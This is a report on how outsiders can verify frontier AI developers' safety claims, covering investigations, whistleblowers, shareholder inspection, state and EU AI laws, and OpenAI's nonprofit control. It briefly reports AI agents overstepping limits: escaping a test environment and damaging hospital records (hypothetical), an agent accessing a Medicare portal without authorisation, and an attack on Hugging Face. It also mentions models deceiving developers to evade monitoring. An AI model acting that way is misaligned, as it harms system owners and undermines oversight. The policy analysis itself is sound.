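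A LessWrong forum commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, and a law to require it if companies refuse. METR defended its substantive conclusions but disclosed that it relies on good relationships with developers, a conflict of interest that refusing payment does not remove. It wrote that concern about discouraging developers from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

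### Embedded evaluators

METR's investigators arrived after the attack, whereas an embedded evaluator would work inside a developer before anything had gone wrong. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers host such evaluators from outside organisations and committed Anthropic to doing so unilaterally. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match the commitment.

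Outsiders can check these pledges only as the companies carry them out. The easiest evidence to check would be the evaluator's name, start date and contract. A developer could truthfully claim to have an embedded evaluator even if it hosted one person for only a month and gave them access to a single project.

The contract should show who pays the evaluator and who can dismiss it. If the developer can do both, the arrangement resembles Gujarat's old system, in which industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Developers could instead pay into a common fund and let another body assign evaluators for fixed terms. Refusing payment, as METR does, is simpler, but the evaluator still depends on the developer for computing power. At the rate METR's team used computing power, 250 working days would require about $17 million worth, although a routine evaluation might need much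 less.

The right to publish may matter even more, because an evaluator who finds a serious problem and can't disclose it gives the public no more information than an employee would. A developer may have good reason to remove dangerous technical details, but much less reason to stop an evaluator from disclosing that the developer refused a request for records. If the contract also required a short public statement every three months, outsiders would notice when one was missing.

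## Whistleblowers, lawsuits and inspection rights

Auditors and outside evaluators usually work on terms the company has accepted, but outsiders can also obtain evidence against the company's wishes. Employees may report what they know, courts can order the company to produce records in a lawsuit, shareholders have a right to inspect some of its papers, and officials can demand records in an investigation. These routes often depend on one another, because judges and agencies usually want some sign of wrongdoing before they order a search, and an employee may provide it.

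### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, tested whether auditors and securities regulators find most corporate fraud at American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They started with investor lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 and removed those that courts dismissed, that settled for less than $3 million or that seemed to punish a company for bad luck. This left 216 cases of alleged fraud, nearly all of which ended without an admission of wrongdoing.

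The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud, which was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for her warnings. In 64 cases the company revealed the fraud itself, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The table shows who exposed the fraud in most of the other 152.

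| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Investors' law firms | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Auditors and the SEC together exposed about as many frauds as employees did alone. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the share exposed by journalists rose to 24% and the share exposed by auditors fell to 7%.

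Employees often learn of a fraud while doing their jobs, while an outsider has to search for it. They are also more likely to report fraud when they can be paid for it. Under a federal law, people who reveal fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. But 82% of the employees who gave their names said that after speaking up they were fired, quit under pressure or lost important duties. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year.

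Auditors' share of detected frauds rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new auditing standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. The study found no evidence that the legal protections Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect.

### How much fraud stays hidden

Studies of exposed frauds miss the ones nobody found. *How pervasive is corporate fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many there are using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. After November 2001, its former clients had to hire new auditors, and journalists and short sellers searched them for other frauds. The paper counts only frauds that began before that month, so companies could not have changed their behaviour in anticipation of the scrutiny.

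The method needs two assumptions. Fraud must have been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies, and the extra scrutiny must have exposed all of it at Andersen's clients. The normal chance of detection is then:

share of other companies caught / share of Andersen's former clients caught

For example, if 1% of other companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients were caught, the normal chance of being caught would be one in three. The actual best estimate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The estimate for all kinds of securities fraud was 47%. The researchers estimated that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

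If the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, the share that stays hidden is even larger than these figures suggest. The method would overstate that share if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies, but the researchers compared the two groups on eight measures of fraud or its likelihood before the collapse and found no sign of this.

Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate that auditors and the SEC expose four to six of every 100 frauds. Of those 100, 33 to 47 come to light, someone other than management exposes about 70% of those, and auditors and the SEC account for 17.5% of that group. The estimate leaves out frauds that auditors and regulators prevent, which may be their main contribution. It also covers only financial fraud. Even fewer people may look for false safety claims, since short sellers have little reason to expose a danger that won't affect the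 share price.

### Court orders and official investigations

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. It can reveal far more than a company would publish. Minnesota's lawsuit against cigarette makers, settled in 1998, opened millions of pages of internal documents to the public. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public some of its founders' private emails.

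However, discovery comes late, because investors who allege securities fraud must first set out strong evidence that the company knew its statement was false. Courts often let companies mark documents as confidential, and the case may settle before the public sees them.

Officials can demand records from a company before accusing it of breaking the law, as the FTC did with Anthropic and OpenAI. But an agency normally keeps what it collects confidential while it investigates.

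### Shareholders' right to inspect records

Section 220 of Delaware's corporate law lets shareholders inspect a company's "books and records" without first suing it for wrongdoing. Pension funds from New York and Colorado used this right after two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed. *Max Oversight Duties* (Shapira, 2022) reports that they obtained more than 44,000 documents, totaling 630,000 pages. The shareholders then sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee safety, and in 2021 a Delaware judge let the case proceed. According to JD Supra's *Recent Boeing Decision Highlights Focus*, the judge noted that no board committee was specifically responsible for safety and that the minutes showed no regular time for discussing it.

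Until March 2025, Delaware law did not define the "books and records" that shareholders could inspect. Courts let shareholders see emails when formal board papers were not enough for their purpose (Perkins Coie, 2025). *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2025) then limited the term to nine categories, including the company's founding document, its annual accounts, the minutes of board and committee meetings, and materials that directors received in connection with actions they took.

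To inspect a company's records, a shareholder must make a written demand under oath, in good faith and for a purpose related to their interest as a shareholder. The demand must describe the purpose and the records sought precisely, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. If the company refuses or doesn't reply within five business days, the shareholder can go to court. A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing needs only a "credible basis" for suspecting it, which Delaware courts call their lowest burden of proof.

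The burden is much heavier for records outside the nine categories. The shareholder needs a compelling reason to see them, and must show by clear and convincing evidence that the stated purpose can't be achieved without those particular records. A magistrate in the Delaware Court of Chancery applied this test in *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc.* (2026), which concerned the sale of a software company. She ordered the company to hand over financial forecasts that the board had reviewed, but refused requests for informal messages about the chief executive's future job and for notes of private board sessions that had no separate minutes. In *Moran v. Unation, Inc.* (2025), in the same court, a shareholder won nearly everything he requested, but the company had failed to defend the case.

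### What a shareholder could learn about a safety failure

Suppose AI agents at a publicly traded Delaware developer escape a test environment and damage a hospital's records. A newspaper quotes two unnamed employees who say engineers warned of the flaw four months earlier. A pension fund that owns shares in the company wants to know what the directors knew.

The newspaper report might be enough to start. McCarter & English's *A New Playbook for Books and Records Demands* describes a March 2026 ruling, *Paramount Global v. Rhode Island*, in which Delaware's Supreme Court considered when press reports based on confidential sources can help establish a credible basis. A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026) reports that the court accepted hearsay if it was reliable enough. The fund's chances would then depend on the record it wanted:

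| Record | Could the fund get it? |
|---|---|
| Minutes of the board and its safety committee | Yes, though the company may black out unrelated parts |
| Slides the board used when it approved the test programme | Yes |
| A safety briefing the board heard without acting on it | Uncertain, because the law refers to materials connected with "actions taken" |
| A record of a board meeting that has no minutes | Possibly an equivalent document, if the court finds it necessary |
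| Engineers' messages, test logs and draft system cards | Only if the fund passes the heavier test |

If the engineers' warning never reached the board, the fund would probably find no record of it. The fund could learn that the directors had not discussed the danger, which might support a lawsuit like the one against Boeing's board, but it would not learn whether the engineers were right. A shareholder today would struggle to get 44,000 documents, but could still get the kind of board minutes that mattered in the Boeing case.

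The law sets no minimum shareholding, so anyone who buys one share of a listed developer can demand to inspect its records, if they can afford a lawyer. But the company may require the shareholder to keep the records confidential. The public might see them only if the shareholder sued and the court unsealed them.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees can know about a failure that was never reported to the board, but a contract may stop them from talking about it. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. The agreements also barred them from disclosing this restriction. Those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said this equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

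OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. Within days, OpenAI dropped the terms for departing employees and told most former employees it would not enforce them. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that other OpenAI agreements had discouraged employees from reporting to regulators.

A threat can work even if the company never carries it out. Before May 2024, if a former employee voiced no criticism, outsiders couldn't tell whether that person had none or had signed away the right to voice it. The agreements were secret, so outsiders didn't know to ask about them.

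### Protection for employees of AI developers

*How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) links the state's SB 53 to concerns that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had raised. The law took effect in January 2026 and also requires developers to publish safety information. It most strongly protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model.

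SB 53 protects covered employees who report violations of the act. It also protects those who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. For either kind of report, employees need reasonable cause to believe that the information shows what they claim, so an honest and reasonable mistake doesn't remove the protection.

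The California Labor Code's *California § 1107.1* (2025) limits the recipients of these reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers with authority over the employee, and covered colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. It excludes journalists and the public. California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and lets employees who win a retaliation case recover their lawyers' fees.

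Other employees have protection only when they report a violation of the law. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the boundary of "covered employee" is unclear and that the law covers only people whose employment contracts fall under California law. An engineer who maintains a database and sees an alarming test result could easily fall outside the definition. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition too narrow.

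Federal law protects people who report particular offences, such as securities fraud, but has no general protection for private-sector employees who report dangers from AI. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and members of the House introduced a companion bill. The act would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports about security flaws and serious dangers to the public. As of late 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed it. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

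### A selective result that breaks no law

Suppose an engineer at a private developer helped test a model's hacking ability with five setups. The model solved 12% of the tasks in one setup and between 35% and 50% in the others. The system card reports the 12% and describes that setup accurately, but leaves out the other four. Assume no law requires the developer to publish the other results, and the omission isn't serious enough to break California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

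If the engineer knew all this and reported it, she would have little protection. There is no violation to report, and a score of 50% on a hacking test doesn't by itself show a specific danger to the public. The developer could probably fire her for telling the attorney general, and if she told a journalist, it might also sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

Her position would be stronger if the developer were publicly traded. Leaving out the four higher scores might then be a half-truth that misleads investors, and she could report it to the SEC. Federal law protects whistleblowers who do this and entitles them to 10% to 30% of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million. But the omission would count only if the missing scores mattered to investors, and they might not.

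A law could protect employees who report any misleading safety statement. But if a developer tried five test setups and published the result from only one, a court would have to decide which setup gives the fairest result, and good researchers may disagree about that. It would be simpler to require every system card to state how many setups the developer tried. Readers who saw "five" would know to ask about the other four, and if the developer falsely wrote "one", an employee could report a violation.

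### Leaks and security secrets

Companies have serious reasons to object to leaks. An employee who publishes a transcript to prove that a model's safeguards failed may also show criminals how to defeat them. Leaked internal documents could help a thief steal the model, and an employee deciding alone may misjudge what is safe to release.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking developers to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Employees would go public only if no adequate process existed, and would still avoid releasing trade secrets unnecessarily. SB 53 similarly lists who can receive employees' reports.

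Confidential channels reduce the security risk, but they make the public depend on whoever receives the report. An attorney general's office may have nobody who can interpret a training log, and an internal channel sends the report to the company itself. One study found that journalists exposed nearly a quarter of corporate fraud when cases were weighted by size, so a system that always kept reports from the press would lose a route that mattered most in the largest cases.

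Many warnings contain no dangerous details. Saying that a company released a model before finishing its safety tests would not help anyone build a weapon, though the test transcripts might. A law could let employees make such warnings public if officials had not responded within, say, 90 days, but require them to send the transcripts only through a secure channel. SB 53 does not go that far, but from 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual anonymized summary of covered employees' reports, so outsiders will at least be able to see whether anyone is using the reporting channel.

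## What AI laws require developers to publish and report

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier AI. They require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act sets broader duties. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which also calls for a framework and incident reports. The rules differ most in whether anyone outside the company must examine the evidence.

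According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, lawmakers risk locking in poor rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. California responded by letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose evidence about those practices, and giving officials some power to verify it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California's law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to depend on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

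### Four sets of rules

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315. The table compares the three state laws and the European rules. For the state laws, it uses AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which is an unofficial copy, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as printed before final passage.

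| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same, for models developed or operating in New York | Same as California | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
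| What the public sees | Framework; a report with each new model | Same, but the framework must go into detail | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce risk |
| What only an authority sees | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Same | Same | Full framework and model reports; incident reports |
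| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, anything other laws protect | Same | Same | Sensitive business information; details that would weaken safeguards |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
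| Independent check | None required | None required | Yearly audit of compliance | Outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions (code) |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states' laws set a national standard in practice because they are so similar and developers offer the same models everywhere.

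Whether a law covers a company depends partly on how much computing power it used in training, which outsiders can only estimate. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have filed a required disclosure statement, so people will at least notice if a well-known company is missing. In that statement, a private developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, but a publicly traded one must name only owners of 50% or more. Anyone looking for a 10% owner of a publicly traded developer will have to use its securities filings.

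The report that accompanies a new model must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer can put all this in its system card. It doesn't have to publish the assessments themselves, so a reader may learn that a test went well without learning how hard it was. If the developer redacts something, it must keep the full text for five years and describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret.

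Developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, usually every three months. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made assessments of these risks public, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The change matters because some of the most serious known incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, involved models that a developer was using or testing internally.

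In Europe, a developer that has signed the Code of Practice must report a model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office before putting the model on the market (ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025)). The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that hasn't signed must still comply with the AI Act but may prove it in another way (Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)).

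China relies mainly on filing and labelling. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, which publishes lists of registered services. Since September 2025, providers must also label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. Outsiders can check whether a service is listed and whether an image is labelled, but they can't normally see the assessments, which deal largely with forbidden content and much less with catastrophic risk.

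### The ban on misleading statements

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. New York and Illinois have adopted the same ban.

California's law reaches further than securities law in some ways. Suppose a private developer writes on its website that its model can't help anyone make a nerve agent, although its own tests found that the model gave expert-level help. If nobody traded the company's shares in reliance on the statement, no investor has a claim under Rule 10b-5. But California's attorney general could sue without proving that anyone believed the statement or lost money.

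The attorney general may also have less to prove about the company's state of mind than an investor, who must show knowledge or recklessness. SB 53 exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement seems to break the law. SB 53 also penalises a large developer that fails to publish a required document, whereas investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over pure silence.

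In other ways the ban is much narrower. To count as catastrophic, a risk must meet the law's high threshold for casualties or damage in a single incident, and that incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack committed without meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades control. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for depressed teenagers falls outside the ban, though consumer law may cover it. The law doesn't define "materially" either. In securities cases, materiality depends on what matters to a reasonable investor, and courts will have to decide whose judgement counts under this law.

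Only the attorney general can seek the penalty. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations. Wilson Sonsini notes that California does not expressly bar them but lets only the attorney general seek civil penalties. The ban applies to every frontier developer, but only large ones can be fined for breaking it.

California's fines are also small. Lawmakers cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception late in the process, according to the Assembly analysis. Anthropic earned about $1 million in revenue every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. In Europe, a company with yearly turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. But *Article 101* of the AI Act, which sets out these fines, covers breaches of the Act and misleading answers to the European Commission. The Act has no direct equivalent of California's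 ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

### "We complied with our framework before release"

Suppose a large developer's framework requires its chief safety officer to approve the results of hacking tests before any release. On 1 March 2028, when all four sets of rules will apply, the company releases a model and states that it complied with its framework before release. The officer does not approve the results until 5 March.

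In California, the company's public report would describe the tests and might mention the approval, but the company would not have to give the date. An employee in a protected safety role could tell the attorney general that week. Without a tip, the attorney general would have little reason to ask, and the false claim might never be exposed.

New York's law would leave outsiders in much the same position at first. However, it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules, and large developers must pay the office's costs. If the office required developers to file the date of each approval, the office could detect the false claim within days. How useful this power is will depend on whether the office has staff who know what to ask for.

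In Illinois, an auditor would have the right to see the approval record. If the 2028 audit finished in February 2029, the company would have 30 days to publish a redacted report, so the public might learn of the late approval in March 2029, a year after the release. An auditor who checked only some of the year's releases might miss the late approval.

Under the Illinois law, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system, and no one repeats a sample of the auditor's checks. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The law refers to generally accepted auditing standards but doesn't name an assurance level or a standard for frontier AI. It also appears to let the developer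 redact the copy of the audit report that it gives to the state.

The European Commission could act soonest. A developer that follows the code would have sent the AI Office a report before the release, and the Commission could ask for the approval record at once. If the company answered with a false date, the Commission could fine it for the answer alone. The public might still learn nothing, because the request and the record would pass between the company and the Commission.

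A published framework can also be out of date. Under the state laws, a developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could remove the approval rule on 28 February, release the model on 1 March and publish the change on 29 March. Until then, outsiders would be judging the release by rules the company had already dropped. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring publication before a change takes effect, as Anthropic's policy did in 2025.

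### Vague and precise frameworks

Under the state laws, a vague framework exposes a developer to less legal risk than a precise one. Suppose one company promises at least 200 hours of testing by two outside teams before each release, and another promises "appropriate testing". Both release a model after 150 hours. The first company has broken the law by not following its framework, and would break it again if it claimed to have complied. The second has probably followed its framework and could legally say so.

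The good-faith exception doesn't remove this disadvantage, because it covers only statements. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework commits a separate violation, with no exception for honest mistakes. In 2024, before SB 53 existed, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late. A company that disclosed a similar breach of its framework today would be admitting a violation. The penalty depends on severity, so a three-day delay might cost little or nothing, but a lawyer would still advise the company to leave the deadline out of its next framework.

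In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. Even an outsider who accepted every fact about the model could not have settled the dispute from the framework alone.

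A developer can also divide its promises between two documents. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. If it broke a promise that appeared only in the voluntary policy, it could argue that it had not broken its compliance framework. The attorney general might reply that SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough to include both documents. Either way, a false statement about following the voluntary policy could violate SB 53's ban on false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

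All three states require a framework to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities, so a general statement of intentions would not be enough. New York also requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. Europe's code requires less detail on at least one point, asking for a "high-level description" of the developer's processes, according to METR (2025), which outlines a framework that would satisfy the code. The AI Office also receives the model reports, so it can ask the developer what a vague sentence meant in practice.

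A stronger remedy would require developers to make a minimum number of commitments that an auditor could mark as met or not met, and would waive the penalty for small breaches that developers self-report. The minimum would stop developers from making only vague commitments, and the waiver would give them less reason to hide a missed deadline.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

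The first delay, from June to August, would not have broken any deadline in the table, because each runs from when the company finds out about the incident. A company that monitors its agents less closely therefore has a later deadline. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists "discover" among the terms the law leaves undefined. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If an alarm went off on 3 August and engineers confirmed its cause on 24 August, a company might claim that its California deadline ran from the 24th, while its New York deadline could run from the 3rd.

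The second delay is easier to measure, even without the exact day in August. Notice on 10 September meets a 15-day deadline only if OpenAI learned of the access on or after 26 August. It misses a 72-hour deadline whatever the date, since even if OpenAI had found out on 31 August, the deadline would have been 3 September. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives the code's range of deadlines as 2 to 15 days. The code allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, and that deadline would also have passed.

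But these deadlines probably didn't apply. SB 53 requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", and three of the four kinds involve actual harm, such as a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that enters a health portal without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer fits none of them. The Assembly analysis lists the narrowing to incidents that cause actual harm among the bill's late changes. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition and weren't yet in force. The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires serious harm or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so it would be hard to apply to Australian records.

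Even if SB 53 had required a report, the developer would have sent it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law lets the state pass such reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but that list does not include foreign governments. The report would also have been exempt from public records requests. The developer could therefore have met every Californian deadline without Australia learning of the access.

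A rule designed for this case would require developers to tell both officials and the system's owner about any unauthorised access by their agents to someone else's computer system. The main objection is that officials could receive hundreds of reports about harmless events and overlook a serious one. Singer and colleagues treat sorting such reports as one of California's unsettled problems, though they also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A developer could send minor cases in a monthly list and report access to hospitals, power grids or government systems within 72 hours.

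### Practice by December 2026

SB 53 has led developers to publish frameworks, but there is little public evidence of how well the state checks them. Mondaq reported early in 2026 that the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving developers contact details in the meantime. By December, the attorney general did not appear to have announced a penalty against any developer. Developers may be complying, or nobody may have found the violations. The state's first annual summary of incidents is due from January 2027. It will combine and anonymise the reports, so readers may learn how many incidents developers reported but not which companies reported them.

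The Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls since 2 August 2026. A demand for information goes to the company, and outsiders may hear of it only if the company or the Commission announces it, or if the Commission imposes a fine. A lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that the Commission has made no demands.

California lawmakers also introduced two bills in 2025 to improve the supply of independent checks. AB 1405 would make auditors of AI systems enroll with the state, follow conflict-of-interest rules and face complaints about misconduct. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and its early version gave developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. Neither bill as introduced would have required a frontier developer to hire an auditor. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had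 included audit requirements in an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed. He has predicted that they could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). New York also left audits out of its final law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports.

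On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press and other outlets reported that the companies had agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no one can enforce it in court. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has named an auditor, but it is much harder for them to learn what that auditor may see, who can dismiss it and what it may publish. A company that falsely claimed to have followed the accord could still face a case under securities or consumer law, or under SB 53 if the claim concerned catastrophic risk.

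### Federal moves against the state laws

The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, although several states have converged on published safety frameworks and others, such as Michigan and Massachusetts, have considered similar bills (CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*). On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned. As of December 2026, Congress did not appear to have passed a law overriding the three states' laws.

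A federal law could require more independent checking than most states do. DLA Piper (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft by two members of Congress, under which the government would license and oversee independent organisations to audit large developers. Virginia has told its officials to study whether such a system would work.

The states have already planned for federal rules on incident reporting. California's emergency office may let a developer follow a federal standard instead of reporting to the state, if that standard is at least substantially equivalent to California's. New York would still require developers to send the state a copy of each report they make to federal authorities. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required independent audits.

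## Nonprofit control: OpenAI

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began as a charity and now runs one of the most valuable private companies in the world. It claims that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls that company and keeps its mission "at the center". Public documents show what legal powers the Foundation has, but it is much harder to find out whether its directors know enough to use those powers and would use them against the company's wishes.

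### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money for computing power. Investors' returns were capped, and the first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

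In 2024, OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October, according to the state Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and the company agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge. In October 2025, the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, and the caps on investors' returns ended.

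The Foundation received about 26% of the new company, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). The Foundation's share has probably fallen since. In March 2026, the company raised $122 billion, which brought its valuation to $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, calculates the Foundation's stake on the assumption that all the money bought new shares:

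26% × (852 − 122) / 852 = 22.3%

That stake would be worth about $190 billion. Any shares the company has issued since March would reduce the percentage further. Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission* reports that the Foundation will receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

The Foundation's control comes from its Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and does not depend on this percentage. Other investors owned 74% of the company, but this did not mean that the nonprofit had "ceded 74% control", as Fortune (2026) wrote.

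### Four parts of the claim

The claim that the nonprofit remains in control has four parts: the nonprofit has the legal power, its directors are independent of the company, they get the information they need, and they are willing to act.

Legal power is the easiest part of the nonprofit's control to check. Anyone can buy a copy of OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware, and the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), which quotes some of the certificate's terms, is free online. As long as the Foundation holds the Class N shares, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and the board can also remove them. Not For Private Gain points out that the right to remove directors is not exclusive. Someone else might be able to dismiss a director, but only the Foundation could choose the replacement. The company also needs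 the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell itself.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models, and it can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that otherwise the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. A board resolution of September 2024 defines the committee's authority, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions. As of September 2026, OpenAI had published neither document, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee had to approve an internal test such as the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

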